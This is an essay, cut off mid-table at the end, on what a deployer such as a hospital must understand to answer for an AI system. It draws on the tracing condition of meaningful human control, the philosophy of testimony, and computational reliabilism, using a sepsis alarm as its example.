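# Relying on experts, certification and testimony to meet the understanding requirement for deploying AI

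## What does someone have to understand before they can answer for an AI system?

Organisations that use AI systems seldom build them or test them thoroughly. They rely on what the maker tells them and on approvals from outside bodies. According to one influential theory, responsibility for harm caused by such a system depends on who understood what the system could do. This is a problem for an organisation that got most of its beliefs about the system from others.

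Suppose a hospital buys a software alarm to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, earlier than its staff do. The alarm reads each patient's vital signs and blood results and alerts the ward when the risk looks high. The medical director signs the contract after reading the vendor's report of its own tests and a regulator's notice clearing the alarm for sale. She does not rerun the tests, and nobody on her staff has the data or training to do so. Some months later, a patient develops sepsis overnight, the alarm does not alert the ward, and the patient dies.

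The company that developed the alarm and sells it under its own name is the *provider*, or vendor. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses a system in its own work. The regulator is the *certifier* here, a body separate from the other two that attests that a system meets stated criteria. Each of the three consists of many people, which matters because the theory requires a person who can answer for the system.

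### The tracing condition

The theory grew out of a debate about weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British organisation Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence from 2013 onwards. The idea was that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him does not meaningfully control the attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered designers and regulators an account of what would count as control, intended to cover cars and health care as well as weapons.

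They propose two necessary conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition is about understanding. Somewhere among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one human agent of whom two things hold:

- (a) this person understands, or is in the position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about in the world;
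- (b) this person understands, or is in the position to understand, that other people may rightly hold them to account for those effects, given the role they occupy.

The condition comes from the "ownership" condition of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible only for what results from a way of deciding that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine it with the idea of tracing, which is usually illustrated with a drunk driver. When she crashes, she is too incapacitated to meet the usual conditions of responsibility, but her responsibility traces back to when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. In the hospital, nobody on the ward that night decided anything about the alarm, so the corresponding moment is the purchase, which the medical director decided on months earlier.

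As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it, ownership has three elements: the agent sees that her decisions have effects, she sees that others may react morally to her because of them, and she bases both views on her evidence in an appropriate way. The tracing condition, which adapts this account, keeps the first two elements but has no separate clause for the third, where one would naturally ask whether a vendor's report is enough evidence.

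### "At least one human agent"

Read literally, the account requires only one person to meet the conditions, and that person can be anywhere in the chain. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adopts this reading, on which meaningful human control exists as long as the conditions hold for some of the many people involved. If a single engineer at the vendor understands the alarm and accepts that she may have to account for it, the tracing condition is met, even if the medical director doesn't understand the alarm at all.

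The original paper is stricter than it first looks, because the same person has to meet both parts "at the same time". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that the commanders will decide wisely. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them, the two groups have all the required understanding, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still find a responsibility gap. The same could easily happen with the hospital's alarm. Nobody would meet the condition if the engineers knew that the alarm performs poorly in patients with kidney failure but assumed that hospitals would allow for this, while the director accepted full responsibility for an alarm she believed to be better than it is.

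Part (a) also covers the effects of the system's use, which depend on where it is used. The engineer may know the alarm's error rates precisely without knowing that this hospital's laboratory returns blood results three hours late at night, or that one nurse covers two wards. So whoever meets part (a) here probably needs information from both the vendor and the hospital. The engineer would have to take the hospital's word for some things, just as the director takes the vendor's.

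Later writers have changed the phrase in different ways. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, ask for "at least one but ideally more" people and note that control over medical AI may be spread across developers, doctors, managers and patients. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) widens the condition to "at least one responsible human or institution". Including institutions matters because a hospital, taken as an institution, might pool what its doctors, managers and technicians each know, and the example of the programmers and commanders was meant to show that pooled understanding is not enough.

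On some views, naming an institution as responsible for an AI system is not enough, because someone eventually has to name a person. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, hold that only human beings, not organisations as such, can be morally responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members.

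The tracing condition is a test for systems. If the vendor's engineer passes it, the alarm may be under meaningful human control (provided it also meets the tracking condition), but that doesn't establish what the medical director needs to know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor who is to remain accountable to her patients must keep the capacity and motivation to understand how the AI system she uses functions and to explain her decision. Likewise, if a public body owes citizens an account, its own officers need that capacity, even if outside IT experts have it. "At least one" therefore looks like a minimum, to which particular roles add their own demands.

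### "In the position to understand"

Someone can be "in the position to understand" a thing without yet understanding it. The phrase is presumably there so that a director who never opened the vendor's report can't escape the condition by being ignorant. But how much does the phrase cover?

Restatements of the theory differ on this point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) drops the phrase and requires a human who understands the system's capabilities. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) refers to a person who understands or is "capable of understanding", which suggests an ability of that person's own. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write of "sufficient knowledge" of capabilities and limitations. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) asks for cognitive and physical capacities that fit the person's role, and awareness of that role. None of these writers presents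 the rewording as a correction, but the choice of wording matters to the hospital. The medical director does not now understand the alarm in any depth, though she could perhaps learn to, given some months and the vendor's data, and she can certainly telephone someone who does.

The requirement cannot sensibly demand a full grasp of a system's inner workings. Abbink and colleagues note that many AI systems, especially those built on deep neural networks, are hard for even their designers to understand fully. Part (a) mentions capabilities and effects, which is a more modest demand. The director would need to know roughly how often the alarm misses sepsis, in which patients, and what happens on the ward when it does. The problem is that she would learn the first two from other people.

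### The pilot and his mechanics

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to this problem in a passage about a pilot. Modern aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, and the pilot is normally supposed to defer to it in a split-second emergency. He can override it, and sometimes should, for instance when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding that plane's system. Before he takes his seat, the pilot must check that this working environment will leave him free to do his duty, or have it "inspected by others on his behalf". If he could have checked but didn't, and is later locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible because of that earlier failure to check.

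Even while checking, the pilot still relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and has to assume their competence and good will. He may therefore bear no responsibility for an accident caused by one of their failures. The responsibility may instead trace back to them, because they had a second-order duty to make it possible for him to do his own duty.

The pilot's duty to check is what van den Hoven calls *meta-task responsibility*. He developed the idea in the 1990s for people who work with computer systems they cannot see into, whose "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp" (*Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*). Anyone who has a task also has a duty to ensure that conditions allow them to carry it out without causing harm. Sattlegger and colleagues quote his original rule for how much checking is enough. People who know they will depend on a system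 should act on its output only after checking whether the system is acceptable, and the cost of checking should be proportional to the expected cost if the output proved inadequate. By this rule, a hospital should check a sepsis alarm much more thoroughly than software that plans the canteen menu.

Designers have a matching duty to leave such inquiry possible. Sattlegger and colleagues apply this to the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 to 2019 used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for fraud risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they received only the scores, not the reasons for them. The design harmed innocent families and left the officials without the means to judge the scores they were acting on.

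In *How to be a responsible slave*, the philosopher Emma Rooksby (2009) thinks that van den Hoven asks too much of users. Rooksby observes that a non-specialist employee will almost always have to rely on an expert's word about the system, and is in no position "to assess the expert's assessment". Even the expert is unlikely to find every bug, or the odd behaviour that emerges when systems are connected. Rooksby therefore holds individuals responsible for their own capacities, so the night nurse should know how to respond to the alarm, but holds the group primarily responsible for checking everything else they depend on. The group may appoint supervisors or commission an independent assessment.

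This seems right about the nurse, since it would be absurd to expect her to audit the software before her shift. For the medical director, though, it mostly moves the problem from the vendor to the assessor. If the hospital hires an assessor, she will still be relying on what someone better informed has told her, just as she does with the vendor. She may gain a second, more independent source, which is worth having, but that doesn't obviously give her understanding.

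The pilot passage gives some support to the view that a deployer who trusts a competent expert is "in the position to understand", and not only the expert. Inspection by others counts as checking, and a pilot who has arranged it has done what he should. The same reasoning could extend to the director, who chose a cleared product, knows whom to ask, and can find out from them whatever she needs to know.

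But the passage is about a duty to check, while the tracing condition is about understanding, and someone can meet the duty through another person and still not understand. The pilot knows that the collision avoidance system passed inspection, but only the inspector knows what it can do. The paper doubts that military commanders understand such weapons and calls for the commanders themselves to have a sound understanding of what the technology can and cannot do, which favours the stricter answer. But it never specifies which answer is intended, and its wording fits both. Philosophers call the director's situation *epistemic dependence*, meaning that her reasons for what she believes lie in other people's knowledge, which she cannot fully check. The theory of control does not settle whether someone in that position can understand or can only believe correctly.

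### Blame, answerability and legal liability

"Responsible" has several senses, and they require different amounts of understanding. To *blame* the medical director is to judge that she did wrong without a good excuse, and that judgment depends on what she knew or should have known. To hold her *answerable* is to say that she owes an explanation of her reasons. *Legal liability* means that the law imposes a penalty or a duty to pay compensation. Some forms of it require no fault and little knowledge, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, while criminal responsibility typically requires a good deal more. The hospital could therefore owe the family money even if nobody in it deserves blame. Porter and colleagues warn that causing a harm does not by itself make anyone blameworthy or liable. They count certification bodies, along with developers, operators and regulators, among those who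 may bear responsibility in some sense.

The clearest example of answerability without blame is one that Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on, and Kiener argues that he owes the parents an answer. Kiener proposes that causing a harm and having a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type are enough to make someone answerable for it. Other philosophers disagree, holding that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's. If Kiener is right, plenty of people may owe an answer when an AI system does harm. In the hospital's case, the director and the vendor's engineers are obvious candidates, and the regulator's reviewers may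 be too.

Such an answer can be brief. The driver may only need to explain that he took proper care and that the failure was beyond his control. By that standard, the medical director can answer for the alarm without understanding much of it, because she can tell the family why she bought it, whose reports she relied on and how she checked them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect more of a doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis, since she must be able to explain the decision itself to her patient. If the family asks why the alarm didn't go off that night, the director will have to ask the vendor and pass on the reply.

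## Can a person gain understanding from someone else's word?

Nearly all of the medical director's beliefs about the sepsis alarm come from what the vendor or the regulator told her. Hardwig (1985) defended such beliefs in *Epistemic Dependence*. He considered a layperson B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim. B has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim and may not be competent to do so, or to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise a large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society found out more.

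He also argued that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A talented person could stop depending on a particular expert by learning that expert's field, but nobody can do this for every field, and someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. If the director set aside the vendor's tests on thousands of patients and judged the alarm by watching it for a week on one ward, she would be thinking for herself but would probably be further from the truth. Asking other experts about the vendor would only lengthen the chain of people she relies on. If she objected to the tests, she would need an expert to tell her whether her objection was a good one.

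Hardwig allowed that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test an argument regardless of who makes it. This exception matters for the hospital because the vendor profits from the sale. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that people who serve as experts should still aim to judge the evidence for themselves. The regulator's reviewers are presumably such people, and the director would gain little from their approval if they simply took the vendor's word.

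### Does someone who defers have any evidence?

Hardwig thought that people who defer have no evidence for what they believe. On his view, the director's reasons to think the vendor's testers know what they are talking about are not evidence that the alarm catches most cases of sepsis. Discovering that the testers have evidence for this does not strengthen the case for the alarm, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence.

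Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that if we have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim, then we have evidence for that claim. *Evidence of Expert's Evidence Is Evidence* (2015) uses probability theory to reach a similar conclusion.

If evidence for a claim is whatever makes the claim more probable, learning about the testers can give the director evidence that the alarm works well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks the alarm is 90% likely to work well if the testers have good evidence that it does, and 30% likely if they don't. At first she thinks their evidence is 50% likely to be good, so her probability that the alarm works well is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. She then learns that the testers are well qualified and have no financial stake in the result, and now thinks their evidence is 80% likely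 to be good. Assuming that facts about the testers bear on the alarm only through the quality of their evidence, her probability that the alarm works well rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Almassi seems to be right about this, but a smaller point of Hardwig's still holds. The director's confidence rests on the testers' data, so nobody should count it as a further finding. Hardwig himself remarks that most of his conclusions need only the premise that the director's reasons depend on the testers' reasons.

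The reply matters for the theory of control. The idea of ownership behind the tracing condition requires, among other things, that people base their views appropriately on their evidence, and a director who defers sensibly can do that. But her probability could rise to 0.99 without her having any idea when or why the alarm fails.

### Knowing and understanding

A student who memorises many facts from a textbook may know a lot and understand very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses this example to introduce the difference. Philosophers usually say that the student lacks a "grasp" of how the facts are connected, and several have tried to replace this metaphor with a list of abilities. In 2011 Stephen Grimm proposed that to grasp a system is to be able to work out how a change in one part would affect the rest, and so to answer "what if" questions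 about it.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a fuller list of the abilities that understanding involves. Suppose the alarm tends to miss sepsis in patients with kidney failure because it relies on a rise in creatinine, a waste product that is always high in these patients' blood. On Hills's account, a director who understands why the alarm fails here can follow somebody else's explanation and give it again in her own words. She can infer the failure from its cause, name the cause when she hears of the failure, and do both in similar cases. Suppose the alarm also relies on a fast pulse. Unlike a director who had only memorised the warning about kidneys, she could work out that it may also miss sepsis in patients on beta blockers, common heart drugs that slow the pulse.

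According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding is simply knowledge. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that ordinary speech distinguishes the two. He imagines someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. She might say that she doesn't really know why the house burned down, or just as naturally that she understands why but doesn't get how the fire started. Hazlett may well be right about ordinary speech. The hospital can leave that question open, because the director who thinks of the heart drugs can prevent a death that the other director cannot.

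### Why understanding might not pass from one person to another

Pessimists hold that testimony passes on knowledge but not understanding. Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017) quotes one of them, Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding, and that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. The classicist Myles Burnyeat similarly observed that a pupil can know on good authority that certain steps prove a theorem and still not see how they do.

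Hills argues that testimony usually does not pass on understanding, because understanding consists of abilities and people develop abilities through practice. For example, it is hard to learn to swim or ride a bicycle from an explanation.

Hardwig had already come close to this view. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. No single person could have done the experiment. Hardwig suggested that either each member knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the team as a whole knows it, in which case knowing can still require understanding. The tracing condition requires one person who understands, so a team's understanding does not satisfy it. If the director knows things vicariously, she has knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that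 she understands anything.

### Why it sometimes does

Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, thinks the pessimists have chosen their examples badly. He compares handing someone a whole corkscrew with handing them its parts, and it would be odd to describe the second as giving them a corkscrew. Pessimists think knowledge is passed on like the whole corkscrew and understanding like the parts.

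Grimm replies that even plain knowledge needs some assembly. A listener who hears that phonemes can take variant allophones learns nothing from it unless she knows some linguistics. And understanding sometimes needs hardly any assembly. While Grimm was waiting at Paddington Station, an announcer said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, and Grimm understood why it was late because he already knew how an ill passenger can hold up a train. In his view, whether a listener gains knowledge or understanding depends on whether she is "primed", meaning that she already has the background to take in what she hears.

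Boyd similarly argues that some things are easy for almost anyone to understand, and others are easy for people with the right experience. A seasoned boxer may understand how to fight a left-hander just from being told that it is like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left. She can relate the new information to connections she already grasps. Boyd accepts that a beginner may get only the groundwork for understanding from the same words.

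Some pessimists argue that understanding is an achievement and that nobody achieves anything by being told. Hazlett rejects both claims. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog nibbling a scrap of it understands at once what happened, without achieving anything. Learning from an expert can be hard work, since the listener has to follow what the expert says and judge whether to believe it. Hazlett also points out that people explain things as well as stating them. A speaker who explains something can use analogies and answer questions, but the listener still depends on the speaker's credibility, as she would with a bare statement.

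The argument from abilities is harder to answer. Hazlett replies that the abilities are consequences of understanding, not parts of it, so the director can predict the trouble with heart drugs because she understands the trouble with kidneys. He adds that people sometimes gain an ability without practice. For example, the chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to judge whether a steak is done by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, and they can do it the first time.

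This reply does little to help the hospital. If the abilities normally follow from understanding, a director who lacks them probably lacks the understanding too. The steak trick works because any cook can already press two things and tell which is firmer, so she is primed in Grimm's sense.

The argument from achievement therefore fails, and so does the general claim that nobody can gain understanding from another person's word. A weaker claim, which Boyd and Grimm both accept, still holds: an explanation gives understanding only to listeners who already have most of what they need. Hills says only that testimony "usually" fails to give understanding, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

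In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) imagines Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that people are warming the climate but who studies the scientific reports and teaches them well. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory of human-caused climate change but not climate change itself, because she rejects the theory. Her pupils believe what she teaches, so they come to understand both. Similarly, a vendor's trainer could give the director an understanding of the alarm without believing in the product himself. But he would have to understand the explanation he was giving, and a salesman who had only memorised the brochure would not understand it.

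Malfatti's distinction between a theory and the thing it describes also matters for the hospital, because if the vendor's explanation is wrong, the director may master it completely and still misunderstand the alarm. Most philosophers agree that a false explanation cannot give anyone an understanding of why something happened. A wrong explanation is a real risk with a deep neural network, since even the designers may be guessing at why it failed.

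### What the hospital can learn from the vendor

The vendor can simply tell the hospital a good deal of what it needs to know:

- how often the alarm misses sepsis, and how often it goes off for patients who don't have it;
- which patients the vendor left out of its tests, such as children or pregnant women;
- which failures the vendor already knows about, such as the one in patients with kidney failure.

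Even these facts take some background knowledge to understand. Suppose the alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 5% of patients without sepsis. In an intensive care unit where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it would go off correctly for 80 patients and falsely for 45. On a general ward where only 20 in 1,000 develop it, the same rates would give 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so about three in four alerts would be false. A director who knows no statistics can only repeat the two percentages, but one who knows some can use them to work out what would happen if the hospital moved the alarm to another ward.

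She needs an explanation to understand the reasons behind a failure, and being a doctor helps her use it. She knows what creatinine is and what beta blockers do. Once an engineer has told her which signs the alarm relies on, she might well spot the problem with heart drugs before the engineer does. A purchasing manager who heard the same explanation would probably just have one more fact to remember. Neither is likely to learn from a conversation how the software combines dozens of measurements into one score.

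Nobody can tell the hospital about a failure that nobody has noticed. Suppose the laboratory replaces a blood analyser, and the new machine sends its results in a format that the alarm cannot read. No error message appears, and the alarm goes off less often. To catch this, someone on the ward has to find it strange that such an ill patient has not triggered an alert, and suspect the data rather than assume the patient is fine. An explanation of what the alarm depends on would help her, but learning when to distrust a lack of alerts probably takes practice, such as reviewing past cases that the alarm caught or missed with someone who knows what happened in each. Malfatti illustrates the pessimists' case with a penalty kick, which nobody learns to take by listening to advice on the bench.

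### What this means for the tracing condition

Part (a) of the condition concerns what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The vendor can give a deployer with enough background an understanding of the system's known capabilities. The vendor can pass on much less about the effects on the hospital's own wards, and nothing about failures it has not discovered.

A person can also meet the condition by being only "in the position to understand". The dispute over testimony suggests a sensible reading of that phrase, which is that the person must have enough background to follow an explanation and be able to get one from somebody who understands the system. Being able to telephone an expert is not enough on its own. The medical director is in the position to understand a good part of the alarm's behaviour, but a manager who could only repeat the vendor's assurances is not, even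 if he has good reasons to believe them.

Part (b), understanding that others may rightly hold one to account, looks easier to meet. Hazlett treats understanding *that* something is so as plain knowledge, so the hospital's lawyer could presumably just tell the director that she is accountable. Yet many philosophers find it odd to take a moral claim purely on trust. Hills's explanation is that a person who does the right thing only because someone told her to is not acting on the reasons that make it right. Jones and Schroeter (2014) disagree, holding that people can learn moral reasons from others and then act for those reasons. In either case, the director needs the reasons for practical purposes. If she knows only that she is accountable for buying the alarm, she may not realise that she is also accountable for leaving it on after the nurses start to complain. If the lawyer explains that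 patients cannot check the alarm and depend on her to see that somebody does, she can probably work that out for herself.

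## Is it enough to know that a system is reliable?

The engineers who built the sepsis alarm may be unable to tell the medical director why it goes off for one patient and not another. But they can show her how often it was right about patients whose outcomes they already knew. She has to decide whether a good record is enough to justify using an alarm that nobody can explain.

Holm (2023) sets out two answers in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if she is offered an explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices.

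### The case for testing over explaining

The philosopher Alex John London, a prominent defender of validation, argues that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so carefully testing whether a treatment works matters more than knowing how it works (quoted in Theunissen and Browning, 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). For example, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. They argue that trust in a drug comes from the trials behind it and the institutions that oversee it, and that this trust would disappear if the public thought the regulator did not care about patients' safety.

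A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

A further weakness of the explanations available for AI systems is that engineers often produce them by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A leading method called LIME fits a linear model to agree with the alarm about one patient. In a linear model, each measurement adds to or subtracts from the score, so the director might learn that a fast pulse raised this patient's score the most. But a straight line that matches a curve at one point will not match it everywhere, as Babic and colleagues explain, so the next patient needs a different line and may get a different explanation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in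 *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that the second model is opaque too, so a doctor who sees a chart of the alarm's "reasons" still has to trust that the chart is right.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's actual reasoning. Even an approximate one may improve users' "functional understanding" (roughly, their grasp of how the system behaves), increase the combined accuracy of doctors and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. The heart drug case supports this view. Testing could reveal that the alarm misses sepsis in patients on beta blockers, but only if somebody thought to look at those patients separately. An explanation of what the alarm relies on gives them a reason to do so. They still have to run the test, because the explanation could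 be wrong.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma give the Validation View a philosophical basis by defending *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek give the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow. In the same way, hospital staff may believe that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy if the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

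Since people cannot see the reliability of such a program by looking inside it, they have to judge it from outside. Durán and Jongsma take over four signs of reliability from the earlier paper:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is just a product of the way somebody built it;
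- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such programs;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who evaluate the program and its results.

They then add transparency, which they call necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that computational reliabilism does not require it. Later versions of the theory widen the list of signs of reliability. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes three broad groups: technical features, the scientific knowledge a system draws on, and its fit with the goals of the communities that have to accept it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another sign, that people and the system do better together than either does alone.

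The theory is unclear about whether anyone has to know that a process is reliable, which matters to the director. According to its basic formula, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can tell that the process is reliable. A nurse who knew nothing about the alarm would therefore be justified in believing it if it was in fact reliable. But *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes justification as a matter of identifying the signs of reliability, which somebody has to do. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that users are right not to defer to a system that lacks demonstrated reliability, a good fit with the field, or openness about its limitations.

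The stricter reading suits the tracing condition better, because that condition rests on an idea of ownership that requires people to base their views on their evidence. On this reading, the director has to know how well the alarm performs on each sign. She will learn most of that from the vendor, so she depends on testimony for the alarm's reliability just as she would for an explanation of how it works.

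Durán and Jongsma do not think a system's reliability settles how doctors should act on its output. In one of their examples, a program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups put safety first, and the program's output supports either choice. Doctors can therefore be justified in believing an output without yet being justified in acting on it.

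Doctors should know the limitations of the systems they use, but Durán and Jongsma do not think they need to understand the inner workings to be responsible. Doctors are already responsible for mistakes made with MRI scanners, even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a scanner gives a radiologist a picture to interpret, whereas the alarm gives the nurse a conclusion, or nothing when it misses a case.

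### From the laboratory to the ward

Google built an AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. According to Theunissen and Browning, the developers trained it on high-quality, well-lit, perfectly centred images, and it was about 90% accurate, roughly the same as a human. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off centre. The system did far worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

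An accuracy score can easily hide this kind of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector correctly classifies 90% of the photographs it can read but cannot read 40 of every 100 taken in a clinic. It will then give a correct answer for only 54 of every 100 patients, and the nurses will have to rephotograph the 40 whose images it could not read or send them elsewhere.

Theunissen and Browning conclude that hospitals need an *institutional explanation*, which covers the people and organisations behind a system more than its calculations. The makers would tell the hospital what they designed the system to do and for whom, how doctors and nurses contributed to the design, how it performed in real use, and who will keep checking it.

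Their discussion of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows the value of this most clearly. The network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other people. This was correct, because hospitals treated asthmatics sooner and more intensively, though doctors took it for a mistake. But a doctor who took a low risk score to mean that a patient needed less care could have killed someone. She could not have learned of this danger from an accuracy score, and a list of the most important factors would just have included asthma. She needed to know that the network predicted what happens to patients *who receive the usual care*.

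A system's reliability can also change after the hospital has bought it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when doctors knew very little about the disease. They think relying on it without an independent test was no longer acceptable eight months later, by which time the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge had all changed. An institutional explanation should therefore include a plan for future audits.

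None of this refutes computational reliabilism. Theunissen and Browning call it essential for developers, and their main complaint is that it concentrates on design and testing in the laboratory. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a cancer program, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Still, a director could go through their four signs of reliability with the vendor without asking about her own wards, where at night the blood results come back three hours late.

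### What patients may want to know

Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system simply because tests have shown it to be accurate, but he thinks this is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he takes from other writers, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the side effects. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, but her doctor cannot tell her.

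Mishra argues in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* that shared decisions do not require explanations of this kind. Babic and colleagues think that people need a justification of the decision instead. If a system allocates donor organs, for example, patients need good moral reasons for the resulting distribution, which a description of the calculation would not provide. Such reasons may be enough for organ allocation, but it is less clear that they would satisfy Holm's patient, who is asking what makes the operation better *for her*.

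Theunissen and Browning relate an anecdote in which the patient lacked much more basic information. After she finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy, the staff pressed her to have another round because an AI system predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had considered or when anybody had last evaluated it. A hospital could ask for all of this information, apart from the factors, before it signs a contract, however opaque the system is.

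### When a clinician cannot check

Suppose the director has all this information, and one night the alarm goes off for a patient who looks well to the nurse. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) discuss clinicians in this position in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. The nurse cannot assess on the spot whether the alert is sound. Ignoring it would put the patient's life at a risk she could not justify at the time, so she is morally obliged to comply. Pozzi and colleagues call her dependence *harmful* because being unable to check the system obliges her to follow it.

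Making the alarm more reliable would not help, and would probably make this problem worse. If most alerts were false, the nurse could defend a decision to wait, but the better the alarm's record, the harder it is for her to defend her own judgement when she disagrees with it.

The nurse may be fully justified in believing that the patient is developing sepsis, so the objection does not defeat computational reliabilism as a theory of belief. The alarm's reliability gives her a duty to comply only if she also has no way to justify doing something else, and that depends partly on the hospital. Pozzi and colleagues call the digitised workplace an "artificial epistemic niche" and end by considering how designing it suitably can address the problem. The hospital could, for example, show on the screen which measurements the alarm used and how old they are. It could also have a doctor on call to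 examine the patient within minutes, and tell nurses in advance when they may wait.

A clinician may also know things that the system does not. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is stable, has bled before and is worried about the drug. She could treat the system's advice as one more piece of evidence and settle on a shorter course, rather than simply obeying or overruling it. This works for the doctor, but the night nurse may have no evidence to weigh against the alert except her impression that the patient looks well.

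Even in better workplaces, staff could not always settle disagreements by following whoever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that who is more reliable can depend on how narrowly the cases are grouped. The alarm might be better than the nurses overall, worse than them for patients with kidney failure, and better again for kidney patients under 40. The hospital can give the nurse all three figures, but she would still have to decide which group to put her patient in, and for very small groups there may be no figures at all.

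The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks a good record is enough to settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma deny that it is. When nobody can check an alert in time, the nurse should probably comply with a well-tested alarm, because the patient is more likely to live if she does. But she is then hardly using her own judgement, and it becomes more important that the people who chose the alarm understood what they were asking her to rely on.

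### The least a deployer must know

Most of these writers have the clinician in mind, and they say less about the person who buys the system. Applied to the medical director, their views suggest roughly these minimums:

| View | What she must know about the alarm |
|---|---|
| Validation (London) | That careful tests have shown it to be accurate at the task the hospital will use it for |
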